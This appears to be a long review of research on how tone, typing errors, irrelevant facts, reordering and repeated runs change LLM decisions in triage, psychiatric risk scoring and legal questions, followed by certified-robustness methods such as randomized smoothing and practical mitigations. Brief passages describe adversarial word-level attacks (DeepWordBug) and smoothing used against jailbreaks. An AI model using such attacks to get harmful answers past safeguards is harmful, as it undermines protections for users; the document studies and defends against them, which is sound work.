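The study has other limits. GPT-4o wrote the changes of tone, so they may differ from how anxious patients write, and it was also one of the models tested. All five models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The physicians judged texts on a screen and could not ask patients questions, which triage nurses do all the time.

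### What changes a human reader's mind

The earlier MedPerturb study compared four models with 36 medical students. The students, whom Gourabathina and colleagues call clinicians, had less training than the physicians in the 2026 study. They recommended managing at home far more often than the models, which almost never did and almost always recommended a test or other resource.

To compare stability, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much a decision on the original text reveals about the decision on the altered one. If P(a, b) is the share of cases with decision a on the original and b on the altered version, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares for each version alone, then

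MI = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

The students had higher mutual information than the models when the gender or style changed, and Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive. But the measure also depends on how varied the decisions are. Suppose a model advises every patient against managing at home, in both versions. Its decisions never change, yet its mutual information is zero because knowing the original decision adds no information about the new one. A student who advises half the patients to manage at home and changes the decision for a tenth of all patients, equally in both directions, scores 0.37. On some questions the models gave nearly every patient the same answer, which may partly explain their low scores. The accuracy losses in the 2026 study are better evidence that models react to tone.

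The students recommended fewer tests and more care at home when they read a case as a simulated conversation or a summary, but the models' recommendations did not shift with the format. The students also agreed with each other less when they read summaries, scoring below 0.21 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

If the summaries had lost important details, the students may have been right to change their advice, and the models' stability would be a fault. The result also matters for hospitals where staff read summaries written by software, because a test of only the triage model's consistency would miss a change in the advice of the people who check the model.

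### Misspelled, misheard and missing words

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, cites an estimate that about 14% of health-related search queries contain typing errors. The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller medical model that sorts texts into categories but doesn't write answers. The tasks were to identify the emotion in a tweet, name the type of disease in a medical abstract, and answer a question about a medical note. BlueBERT did only the first two, after training on examples of each.

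Each text had typing errors, words replaced by similar-sounding ones ("disease" and "decease"), or missing words, at three levels of severity. There were 72 combinations of model, task, type of change and severity. The table counts these combinations by how their scores changed from the score on the original text.

| Change to the text | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
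|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Words that sound alike | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The study's main result is that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases and dropped catastrophically in 15. Those 270 cases count the same combinations several times, because accuracy, precision, recall and a mixture of the last two are all calculated from one set of predictions. If each combination is counted once, performance was stable or better in 40 of 72, about the same share, and dropped catastrophically in four, all because of missing words.

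Removing words often removes facts, so a different answer may be correct. If a question about a drug's effect on a symptom no longer names the symptom, a model can't be expected to identify it. The typing errors and sound-alikes are the fairer test of consistency. In a third of those 48 combinations, the score fell by more than 5%, although at the higher levels the text contained far more errors than most patients make. The sound-alikes were the first suggestions of an online dictionary service, which turned "did" into "deed" and "in" into "inn". Speech recognition software uses context to choose words and seldom makes mistakes like these.

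A model's score can rise without the model understanding the text any better. One medical abstract on gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease". A model first classified it as a tumor, which didn't match the label, then switched to the expected answer when the researchers damaged the words "carcinoma" or "cancer". The score improved because the model could no longer read the most important word. The label is also questionable, since gallbladder cancer is both a tumor and a disease of the digestive system.

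### Irrelevant facts in a risk score

An accurate patient record can still contain many facts that are irrelevant to the decision. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 psychiatric patients and asked four models to score each one's risk of being hospitalized. The original profiles had 15 relevant facts, such as the diagnosis and recent loss of interest. They then added up to 50 irrelevant facts in random batches of five, such as eye color, favorite season and whether the patient liked chocolate.

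They combined 11 versions of each profile with four prompts and ran every combination five times on each model, for 44,000 runs in total. One prompt was neutral, and the others asked for logic, attention to human impact, or expert clinical judgment. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For each patient, instability was the absolute difference between two average scores:

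Δ = |average score with added facts − average score without them|.

Panda and colleagues tested whether Δ grew as they added more facts. In their detailed results, the growth was significant at the study's corrected threshold in eight of the sixteen combinations of model and prompt, although they describe significant effects in all models and prompts in their summary.

| Model | Prompts with significant growth in Δ |
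|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 4 |

The largest rise in Δ came with the first five facts, which Panda and colleagues take as a sign that a little irrelevant detail is enough to unsettle a model. Some of that rise would appear even if the models ignored the new facts completely. Without added facts, Δ is zero by definition, because each average is compared with itself. With added facts, it compares two separate sets of five runs, and random variation makes these differ. If single scores have a standard deviation of s and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected Δ is

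s × √(2/5) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.5s.

The first step therefore adds about half a standard deviation of ordinary repeat-run variation. A second set of runs on the original profile would have shown how much of the rise this explains. The later growth in Δ is more convincing, though it too could come from more scattered scores rather than a steady shift.

The models also listed how much each fact had contributed to the score. Some of these lists would be hard to defend to a patient. One lowered the risk by 0.2 because the patient donated blood, and another raised it by 0.5 because the patient had a driver's license, which the model described as a possible barrier to getting care. But some of the prompts required the contributions to add up to the score, which makes a model more likely to give every fact some weight. Panda and colleagues also acknowledge that the lists may not reflect how the model reached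 the score.

A few of the "irrelevant" facts, including exercise, relationship status and volunteering, may have some bearing on mental health, and a psychiatrist might reasonably ask about them. The study also had no psychiatrists score the same profiles and did not turn the scores into decisions to admit patients. It is good evidence that extra facts can change a score, but it doesn't show how many patients would be treated differently.

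### The same legal question asked twenty times

Researchers testing models on legal questions have studied variation between repeated runs more than the effects of noisy text. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which three judges had split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 model to reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that other models would not recognize the case. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which side should win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words and at temperature 0.

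Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%. They tested o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 28%. However, o1's temperature was fixed at 1, where some variation is expected.

These percentages are worst-case figures and rise with the number of runs. If a model has a 3% chance of favoring the less likely side on each run, the question would count as unstable 46% of the time with 20 runs, but only 14% of the time with five. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions roughly like this, with all but one or two answers in agreement. The chance that two litigants with the same case would get different answers is therefore well below 43% or 50%.

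The questions were also chosen to be hard. Judges had disagreed about every one, and the models' answers matched the court's only about half the time (46% to 54%). A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only differences in how much weight the answers gave each argument.

Variation can be harmful even when either outcome is reasonable. Virginia's supreme court removed a judge from office for settling a difficult custody dispute by tossing a coin, although either parent might reasonably have won. Courts are expected to have a reason for choosing one side. When a model writes a well-argued opinion for whichever side it happens to pick, the opinion hides that the model had no such reason.

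Asking several models would reveal some of these cases, because the unstable questions depended mostly on the model. Still, all three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 or so expected if their instability were unrelated. Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring, because the models agreed with each other in 70% to 79% of answers, much more often than they agreed with the courts. The summaries may have favored one side, or similar training may have given the models the same tendencies.

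All the models in this test date from 2024. *What 12,000 Tests Reveal About AI and Legal Consistency* describes its author's later study, which also included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each task ran 1,000 times with settings chosen to limit variation. The table gives the range of consistency across the four models.

| Type of task | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
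| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

On complex tasks, answers counted as consistent only if both the conclusion and the reasoning matched. Two answers that found the same contract unenforceable for different reasons would count as inconsistent, so conclusions must have flipped less often than the table suggests. At 1,000 runs per task, the 12,000 tests would cover only 12 combinations of model and task, so the percentages are precise for those tasks but may not hold for others.

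The difference between the rows is consistent with small rounding differences building up over a long answer. A law firm would probably get steadier results by splitting a long question into short ones, which the article also recommends.

### Changed wording in legal questions

People without a lawyer will rarely give a model a court's own summary of the facts. Lou and Shin tried to imitate such users in a small test by adding typing errors and scene-setting details to 100 law-exam questions. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1-nano sometimes began its answer by pointing out a likely typo, even though the prompt asked only for a choice.

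Adding scenery generally lowered accuracy, even though it is easy to ignore because it is clearly not a fact of the case. Lou and Shin expect a larger drop from details that are related to the dispute but legally irrelevant, which people without lawyers tend to include.

The study is too small to establish how much worse these models do on the altered questions, and it had no lawyers answer them. More importantly, typing errors may be the smallest part of the problem. Lou and Shin describe an experiment in which ordinary people and trained lawyers wrote claims from the same facts for a mock online court. The ordinary people were worse at reporting the details that mattered, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated theirs lower.

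Some US judges and scholars have asked LLMs how an ordinary reader would understand a word in a law or contract. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested this use in English and found that small changes to the prompt altered the models' judgments. Even the best models predicted native speakers' views poorly. A judge who tried only one prompt could mistake an effect of its wording for evidence of a word's ordinary meaning.

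Models can, however, be steadier than human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to professional judges and law students. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy. GPT-4o, like the students, was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, and prompts meant to make it behave more like the judges failed.

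If the defendant's appeal to sympathy should have no effect on the ruling, GPT-4o was more consistent than the judges in this test. But the test covered only one case and one model, and the medical studies found GPT-4o quite sensitive to emotional language. Posner and Saran call the model a "formalist" judge, one who applies the rules without considering the person. Some lawyers would say that a judge who ignores everything but precedent neglects part of the job.

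### Effects compared across fields

Comparisons of models with people are just as mixed outside medicine and law. Experts varied less than a leading model in the data analysis that Perrett and colleagues studied, but both experts and models were inconsistent in the disability study.

The effects in the table below are measured on different scales. A loss of accuracy is a net figure, in which newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. For instability over 20 runs, a question counts as unstable if even one run gives a different answer.

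| Field and source | Noise | Models | Size of effect | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, *Sense and Sensitivity* | Gender and tone | 5 | 1.3 to 14.2 points of accuracy lost where the physicians' majority held | Physicians gained 0.8 points, on cases selected for their agreement |
| Triage, Gourabathina and colleagues | Gender, style and format | 4 | Lower mutual information than people for gender and style | Medical students reacted more to format |
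| Health texts, Joshi | Typing errors, sound-alikes and missing words | 3 | Score fell by more than 5% in 32 of 72 combinations | None |
| Psychiatric risk, Panda and colleagues | Irrelevant facts | 4 | Instability grew in 8 of 16 combinations | None |
| Medical questions, Du and colleagues | Order of options | 5 of 23 | 4.5% to 16.6% of decisions changed | None |
| Appeals, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | None (20 identical runs) | 3, plus o1 | Both sides favored at least once on 10.6% to 50.4% of questions; o1 on 28% of 50 | Judges had split on every case |
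| Legal tasks, *What 12,000 Tests Reveal* | None (1,000 identical runs) | 4 | 17% to 61% consistency on complex analysis | No matching figure |
| Law exams, Lou and Shin | Typing errors and scenery | 3 | Accuracy generally fell, on 100 questions | None |
| War crimes appeal, Posner and Saran | Sympathetic defendant | 1 | No effect of sympathy | Judges were influenced |
| Gene selection, Riasat | Two similar prompts | 3 | Overlap between gene lists from 0.08 to 1.00 | None |
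| Voice assistant requests, Ganesh and colleagues | Typing errors | 28 | 1.3 to 25.9 points of accuracy lost | None |

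## Proving that small changes cannot alter a prediction

If any of 50,000 words can replace each word in a 20-word message, changing two words gives almost 500 billion versions, far too many to test. A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same for all of them. The certified radius is the largest number or share of words that can change while the proof still holds.

For small models, researchers can certify predictions by calculating how far each internal value could move. Zhang and colleagues judged this very difficult for LLMs and instead used randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's answers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses randomized smoothing because it works with any model.

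### A vote among copies with hidden words

Randomized smoothing by hiding parts of the input began with images. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) hid random pixels. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to text and named it RanMASK.

Suppose a patient writes to triage software: "My chest has felt tight since this morning and my left arm is heavy. I am 58 and I smoke."

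1. It replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with a placeholder.
2. It asks the model for a triage level, given only the remaining words.
3. It repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times with new random choices.
4. It returns the most common answer.
5. It calculates a lower bound on the share of all possible copies that would get this answer.

One copy might show only "chest", "tight", "morning", "arm", "58" and "smoke", and another only "My", "has", "since", "and", "is" and "am".

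The lower bound accounts for chance variation in the sample. If 450 of 500 copies (90%) get "emergency", the 95% lower bound is about 87.5%. If 410 copies (82%) do, it is about 79%.

Researchers call the whole voting system a smoothed model, and the certificate holds only for that system. If a clinic certifies the smoothed model but uses the ordinary model to make decisions, the certificate does not cover those decisions.

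### Why a large majority is safe

Let L be the number of words in the message, m the share of words that the software hides, and d the share of words that change. Let p be the lower bound from the last step. The smoothed model's prediction cannot change if

p − βΔ > 0.5, where Δ = 1 − C(L − dL, L − mL) / C(L, L − mL).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each copy keeps L − mL words, so there are C(L, L − mL) possible copies, of which C(L − dL, L − mL) contain none of the changed words. Δ is therefore the share of copies that contain at least one changed word. β is the share of those copies for which the model gave the winning answer before the change.

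The condition works because hiding the same positions in the original and altered messages produces identical copies whenever those positions include every changed word. The model gives identical copies the same answer, so only the remaining copies, a share Δ of the total, can change their votes. The original winner received at most βΔ of the total vote from these copies, so it can lose no more than that. If it still has more than half the votes after that loss, no other answer can overtake it.

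Levine and Feizi point out that this proof concerns the vote over all possible copies, while a real system counts only a sample. If 51% of all possible copies of the altered message are labeled "emergency" and the rest "same-day", a vote of 1,000 randomly chosen copies will go to "same-day" about a quarter of the time. Their system therefore abstains when the vote is too close, and a clinic could send such cases to a nurse.

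### A message of twenty words

Setting β to 1 is always safe, because it assumes that the winner loses every vote it could lose. If each copy of the 20-word message keeps six words, a single changed word is visible in 30% of copies. Δ is 0.3, so p must exceed 0.8. With two changed words,

Δ = 1 − (14 × 13) / (20 × 19) = 0.52,

and p would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible.

Keeping fewer words lowers the required share but leaves the model less text on which to base its prediction. The last column of the table gives the share of copies that contain at least one of the words "chest", "tight", "left", "arm" and "heavy".

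| Words kept | p needed for one changed word | p needed for two | Copies with a symptom word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | impossible | 87% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.695 | 45% |

Suppose the model answers "emergency" whenever its input contains any of these five words and "routine" otherwise. With six words kept, "emergency" wins 87% of the votes, enough to prove that no change to a single word can alter the prediction. With two words kept, the proof requires a smaller share of the votes, but "emergency" gets only 45% and loses. For this model, no number of kept words gives a proof that covers changes to two words.

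### When an estimate replaces β

Zeng and colleagues wanted larger radii, so they replaced β with p. The condition becomes p(1 − Δ) > 0.5. In the example with six words kept and one word changed, p has to exceed 0.71 instead of 0.8.

Setting β = p can certify an unsafe prediction. Suppose the model answers "emergency" on all of the 30% of copies that show "chest" and on 65% of the others. Then p = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.755. With β = p, the left side of the condition is 0.53, so the software issues a certificate for any one-word change. But replacing "chest" with a word that always makes the model answer "same-day" lowers the share for "emergency" to 0.455 and flips the prediction. The correct β for a change to "chest" is 1, which makes the left side 0.455, so the software would issue no certificate.

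Zeng and colleagues checked the approximation by choosing random positions for the changed words, and found β very close to p. But this would happen with any model, because every copy keeps the same number of words and therefore counts equally when β is averaged over all positions, which makes the average exactly p. The worst case depends on the most influential words, for which β can be much higher than average.

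The loss from setting β to 1 is usually moderate. For a 38-word text with four words kept, certifying against five changed words requires a p of 0.95 with β set to 1 and 0.90 with the approximation, and certifying against six is impossible either way. But a certificate that fails for the word "chest" is not a proof, and other work has copied the approximation. *MaskPure* (2024) also sets β to p, and Zhang and colleagues follow the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues.

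### How far the word proofs reach

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on sorting short news items into four topics (AG News) and on labeling single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). They used RoBERTa, a small language model, which they trained on texts with some words hidden. They report a median certified radius of five words on AG News and two on SST-2.

These radii appear to be one word too large. When the software hides 20% of the words, a single changed word is visible in 80% of copies, so Δ is 0.8 and the condition fails even if the model predicts the same label for every copy. Yet the study reports a median radius of one word at this setting. Its published algorithm starts at zero changed words and adds one after each success, so it returns the first number that fails instead of the last one that passes. The corrected medians would be four words and one word.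 *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reran RanMASK on AG News with 80% of the words hidden and got a median of two words, where Zeng and colleagues report three.

Hiding more words extends the proof to larger changes but lowers accuracy. On AG News, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST-2, it fell from 92.4% with 20% hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and was no better than chance with 90% hidden. Many of the words in a news item usually indicate its topic, but the verdict of a review may depend on a single word, such as "love". The meaning of a triage message can also be clear from many of its words or depend on just one.

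### Letting the model fill the gaps

An LLM not trained on texts with gaps makes more mistakes on them, which lowers p and shrinks the radius. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called SelfDenoise, in which the LLM first guesses the hidden words and then classifies the completed text. The proof still works because the LLM guesses from the visible words alone, so if every changed word is hidden, the original and altered messages produce the same completed text.

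They tested this on Alpaca, an early open LLM that newer models have long overtaken. To measure resistance to attack, they used DeepWordBug, a program that finds the words that most influence a prediction and misspells up to 10% of the words in the text. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. SAFER is an older method that makes copies of the text with synonyms swapped in and takes a vote over the predictions for them.

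| Method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% |
| SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 83.0% | 55.5% |
| RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% |

SelfDenoise recovered about a third of the accuracy that Alpaca lost under attack on SST-2, without reducing accuracy on clean text. Each figure comes from 200 texts, so the SST-2 gain over Alpaca alone amounts to 25 texts. Some of that gain may reflect a weakness in the attack. Programs like DeepWordBug search for harmful edits by tracking changes in the model's scores, and Zeng and colleagues found that a majority vote can mislead this kind of search.

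These accuracy figures have no certificates, because Zhang and colleagues hid only 5% of the words in the attack test, and a certificate is possible only if the software hides more than half. They hid up to 90% of the words to obtain certificates, so the proofs do not apply to the version that resisted attacks best.

Filling the gaps also contributed less to the certificates than the method's name suggests. When 5% of the words could change, SelfDenoise certified 11.5% more texts than RanMASK on SST-2 and 26.3% more on AG News. (These must be relative gains, since the test used 100 texts and any absolute difference would be a whole number of percentage points.) The gain on AG News came from deleting the placeholders for hidden words, because the best setting for that test hid 80% of the words, and when 70% or more are hidden, SelfDenoise deletes the placeholders and classifies the remaining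 text instead of guessing the missing words.

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, repeats the table and corrects a passage that had assigned an AG News result to SST-2. It switches from filling to deleting at 60%. It also uses the method against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. Against one attack that adapted to the defense, the share of harmful requests that the model detected and refused rose from 28% to as much as 68%.

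### Synonyms and a gap in the proof

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that SelfDenoise is too slow and never checks its guesses. Its own method has an LLM shorten the text to its most informative words, then makes 1,000 copies with synonyms swapped in at random. It groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. With GPT-3.5, the average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 versus 1.38 for SelfDenoise, 3.51 versus 3.08 on AG News, and 1.16 versus 0.92 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

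The proof doesn't fit this method as described. It assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever no changed word is visible, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If "hypertension" becomes "hypotension", the software looks up substitutes for a different word, so the copies differ even though the changed word has disappeared. SelfDenoise avoids this because it guesses replacements without using the hidden words.

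Shortening the text causes another problem. The radius applies to the shortened version, but changing one word in the full message could lead the LLM to keep different words, so the shortened version might change by several words.

The arithmetic result also gives reason for doubt. The bound multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which plays the same role as β. If γ is set to 1, the safe value, a radius of one word requires the software to hide more than half the words, and few arithmetic problems can be solved with half their numbers missing. Even a valid certificate would be undesirable here, because it would prove that the answer stays the same when a number in the problem changes, for example from 48 to 84.

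### Inserted and deleted words

Certificates that count replaced words don't cover a message with one extra word, because every later word moves to a new position. Huang and colleagues solved this in CERT-ED by randomly deleting words from copies of the message instead of swapping them for placeholders. The copies don't preserve the words' original positions, so the certificate covers any mix of inserted, deleted and replaced words.

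For a choice between two options, the condition has the same form as before. If the software deletes each word with probability q, all traces of r edits disappear from a copy with a probability of at least qʳ, so the prediction is safe if

p − (1 − qʳ) > 0.5.

The table gives their results with RoBERTa, which they trained on texts with deleted words.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, smoothed model | Median radius in words |
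|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Length alone doesn't produce a large radius. Film reviews and spam emails were about equally long, but the radius for reviews was a third as large. The medians of six are the highest possible at the 90% deletion rate used for those texts, because 0.9⁷ is below 0.5. Six words are still less than 3% of the average email in the set.

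A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of long texts, so that about the same number of words remains whatever the length. This raised the average radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to about five more words in the radius, because each extra word multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

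### What a proof costs

Every certificate needs many model calls. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the answer and another 5,000 to certify it, and Huang and colleagues used 5,000 in total. SelfDenoise used 500 copies to estimate p, but it may call the LLM twice for each copy, once to fill the gaps and once to classify. At 6,000 calls per message, a group of clinics with 500,000 messages a year would need three billion calls. This may be affordable with a small typed decision model, but probably not with a large LLM that writes its reasoning before each answer.

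A November 2026 method reduces computation by giving up the proof for each individual text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, run the computationally demanding certificate on a sample of unlabeled texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new text, the software compares the model's confidence on one randomly altered copy with this threshold. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future texts will both pass this check and have a flipped prediction.

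In the test on AG News, the full certificate covered 89.3% of texts against one inserted word, and the check that needs less compute passed 70.7%. The figures were 61.8% and 23.9% for three inserted words, and 14.6% and 4.5% for five. The guarantee is weak for five words because the 5% limit applies to all texts. If only 4.5% pass, the guarantee would hold even if every one of them were wrong.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the check for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as monitoring, or for deciding which texts need the full certificate. They also warn that the check may fail more often for some groups of inputs, which in a clinic could include messages from patients who write in a second language.

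### What the radius means for a patient

A certificate for the message a patient sent can also cover the message the patient meant to send, which the clinic never sees. This works when the certificate covers every kind of edit, because the distance between two texts is then the same in both directions. If the received message has a certified radius of two words and the patient mistyped no more than two, the intended message would have got the same prediction. The clinic doesn't need to know which words are wrong or what the right triage level is.

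But a hurried message can easily contain more changes than such a radius allows. The invented patient who typed "my chset has felt tihgt since this mornign" also wrote "im" for "I am", which makes five edits in a message of 17 words, even if the software ignores capitals and punctuation. Rephrasing changes a message even more, and the rewordings that Faghih and colleagues tested lie far outside any radius reported for short texts.

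Certificates also cover replacements that should change the answer, such as "denies" becoming "reports" in "patient denies chest pain". An accurate model should therefore have a radius of zero wherever replacing one word changes the correct answer, and a clinic that required a minimum radius for every message would be requiring the model to make mistakes in those cases. Zeng and colleagues define an attack as a change that keeps the true answer the same, but their condition does not include this restriction.

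SAFER avoids this by allowing only synonyms from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues reject such lists, which makes sense when an attacker chooses the words, but a clinic worried about typing errors can list many of the likely ones. The invented patient's clean message has 57 letters, and each key has about five neighbors, so there are fewer than 300 versions with one wrong letter. Running the model on all of them would prove consistency under a single keyboard error, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same text. This proof would apply to the ordinary model, take less computation than most certificates, and exclude the change from "denies" to "reports". The method doesn't extend to many errors, because two wrong letters already give about 40,000 versions.

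## Making predictions more consistent without a proof

A hurried message often contains more errors than any certificate covers, so developers also use methods that reduce flips without ruling them out. They correct the text before giving it to the model, change how they ask the question, retrain the model, or combine several answers.

### Correcting the text

The method that takes the least computation is to run a spelling corrector over the message before the model reads it. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 yes-or-no questions and 100 arithmetic problems, with errors in 10% of words. They also tried a prompt that told the model to expect errors, and self-repair, in which the model rewrites the text itself. In a separate test, the larger Llama-3.3-70B did the rewriting. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the study's recovery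 percentages.

| Method | Yes-or-no, keyboard errors | Yes-or-no, swapped letters | Arithmetic, keyboard errors | Arithmetic, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning in the prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Rewriting by the larger model | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors had lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in the tests of the first three methods and by 7 to 21 points in those of the last. The spelling corrector gained five correct answers and lost five, so accuracy did not change. Self-repair recovered half the loss on arithmetic with keyboard errors, but it reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 73% to 13% or less. Zhu and colleagues say the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the model probably also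 failed to give a usable yes or no in many cases.

Correctors fail because a misspelled word can be equally close to two real ones. If a patient types "quindine", adding one letter gives "quinidine", a drug for irregular heartbeat, and removing one gives "quinine", a drug for malaria. "Hyprtension" is one letter away from both "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure). A wrong correction is in one respect worse than the misspelling, which at least showed that something was wrong.

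A spelling corrector usually cannot fix a mistyped number, because the result is usually still a valid number and a dictionary cannot show which one the writer meant. A clinic could set its corrector to skip drug names and numbers, but then the most dangerous errors would stay in the text.

Zhu and colleagues also built a more careful corrector, which looked for words that were rare, unexpected or split into unusual tokens. It was fairly good at finding the damaged words but restored the original only 67% to 70% of the time. In eight combinations of model and task, it never raised accuracy significantly and lowered it once. When the researchers supplied the tokens of the clean words, accuracy returned to normal on all four models, so the models could solve the problems but the damaged text lacked some of the information they needed.

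### Changing how the question is put

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can raise its accuracy without making it less sensitive to typing errors. In the same study, GPT-4o answered 42% of clean arithmetic problems correctly when it had to answer directly, and 40% when letters were swapped. With written steps, it answered 90% and 70% correctly. Accuracy was higher in both cases, but the loss from typing errors grew from 2 points to 20. Written steps did not consistently help on the other three sets of questions.

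Developers can easily rename the options in a typed decision model. In the name-swapping test by Sun and colleagues, using 0 and 1 instead of "yes" and "no" cut Laya's flip rate from 76.9% to 6.5%, and random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well. The test swapped option names rather than adding noise to the text, so it doesn't show that neutral names protect against typing errors.

Neutral names can also reduce accuracy. With the names in their normal places, Laya's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) was 87.2% with "yes" and "no" and 83.7% with 0 and 1. The loss was much larger on questions with more than two options. Names that look neutral may not be neutral. Open-Jev, another open model of this type, flipped on 26.0% of questions with A and B, 19.5% with "yes" and "no", and 3.6% with 0 and 1. A developer therefore has to test the names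 on the model in use.

### A harness for diagnosis

A more thorough way to restructure a task is to run the model inside a harness, software that controls what the model reads and when its answer counts. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a harness for diagnosis and tested it on 1,050 published cases. Each case has ten possible diagnoses and about 26 findings, which the model receives one at a time. After each finding, the model either waits or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case. Without the harness, changing only the order of the early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

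Before any patient arrives, an LLM goes through other published case reports and compiles a reference work. It records which diseases resemble each other and which findings tell them apart. The harness then repeats these steps for every new finding:

1. It adds the finding to a complete record of the case.
2. It looks up the possible diagnoses in the reference work and gives the model the relevant pages, kept separate from the patient's record.
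3. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits. It sees every finding but only its own last two actions, so that a long run of waiting doesn't influence it.
4. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model reviews the proposal. The review quotes the findings that favor this diagnosis over the others and names any missing information that could change the choice.
5. The software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record, and allows one attempt to fix a faulty one.
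6. It submits the diagnosis if the review accepts it, finds no important gap and has valid quotations. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

To test consistency, Feng and colleagues inserted a repeated finding, an irrelevant sentence or a paraphrase of an earlier finding. Across these three kinds of insertion, the models changed their outcome in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases without the harness and in 1.1% to 3.8% with it. The table shows the average for the three kinds and, separately, the results for reordering.

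| Model | Flips after insertion | Flips after reordering | Cases left unanswered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.8% → 1.7% | 37.4% → 1.8% | 2.7% → 2.4% | 60.9% → 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.8% → 3.3% | 28.5% → 4.5% | 16.4% → 6.0% | 50.9% → 62.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.3% → 1.5% | 32.1% → 0.9% | 5.3% → 2.9% | 60.2% → 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% → 1.2% | 33.0% → 2.0% | 39.3% → 1.3% | 42.9% → 68.4% |
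| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.0% → 3.3% | 44.5% → 2.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% | 34.2% → 85.3% |

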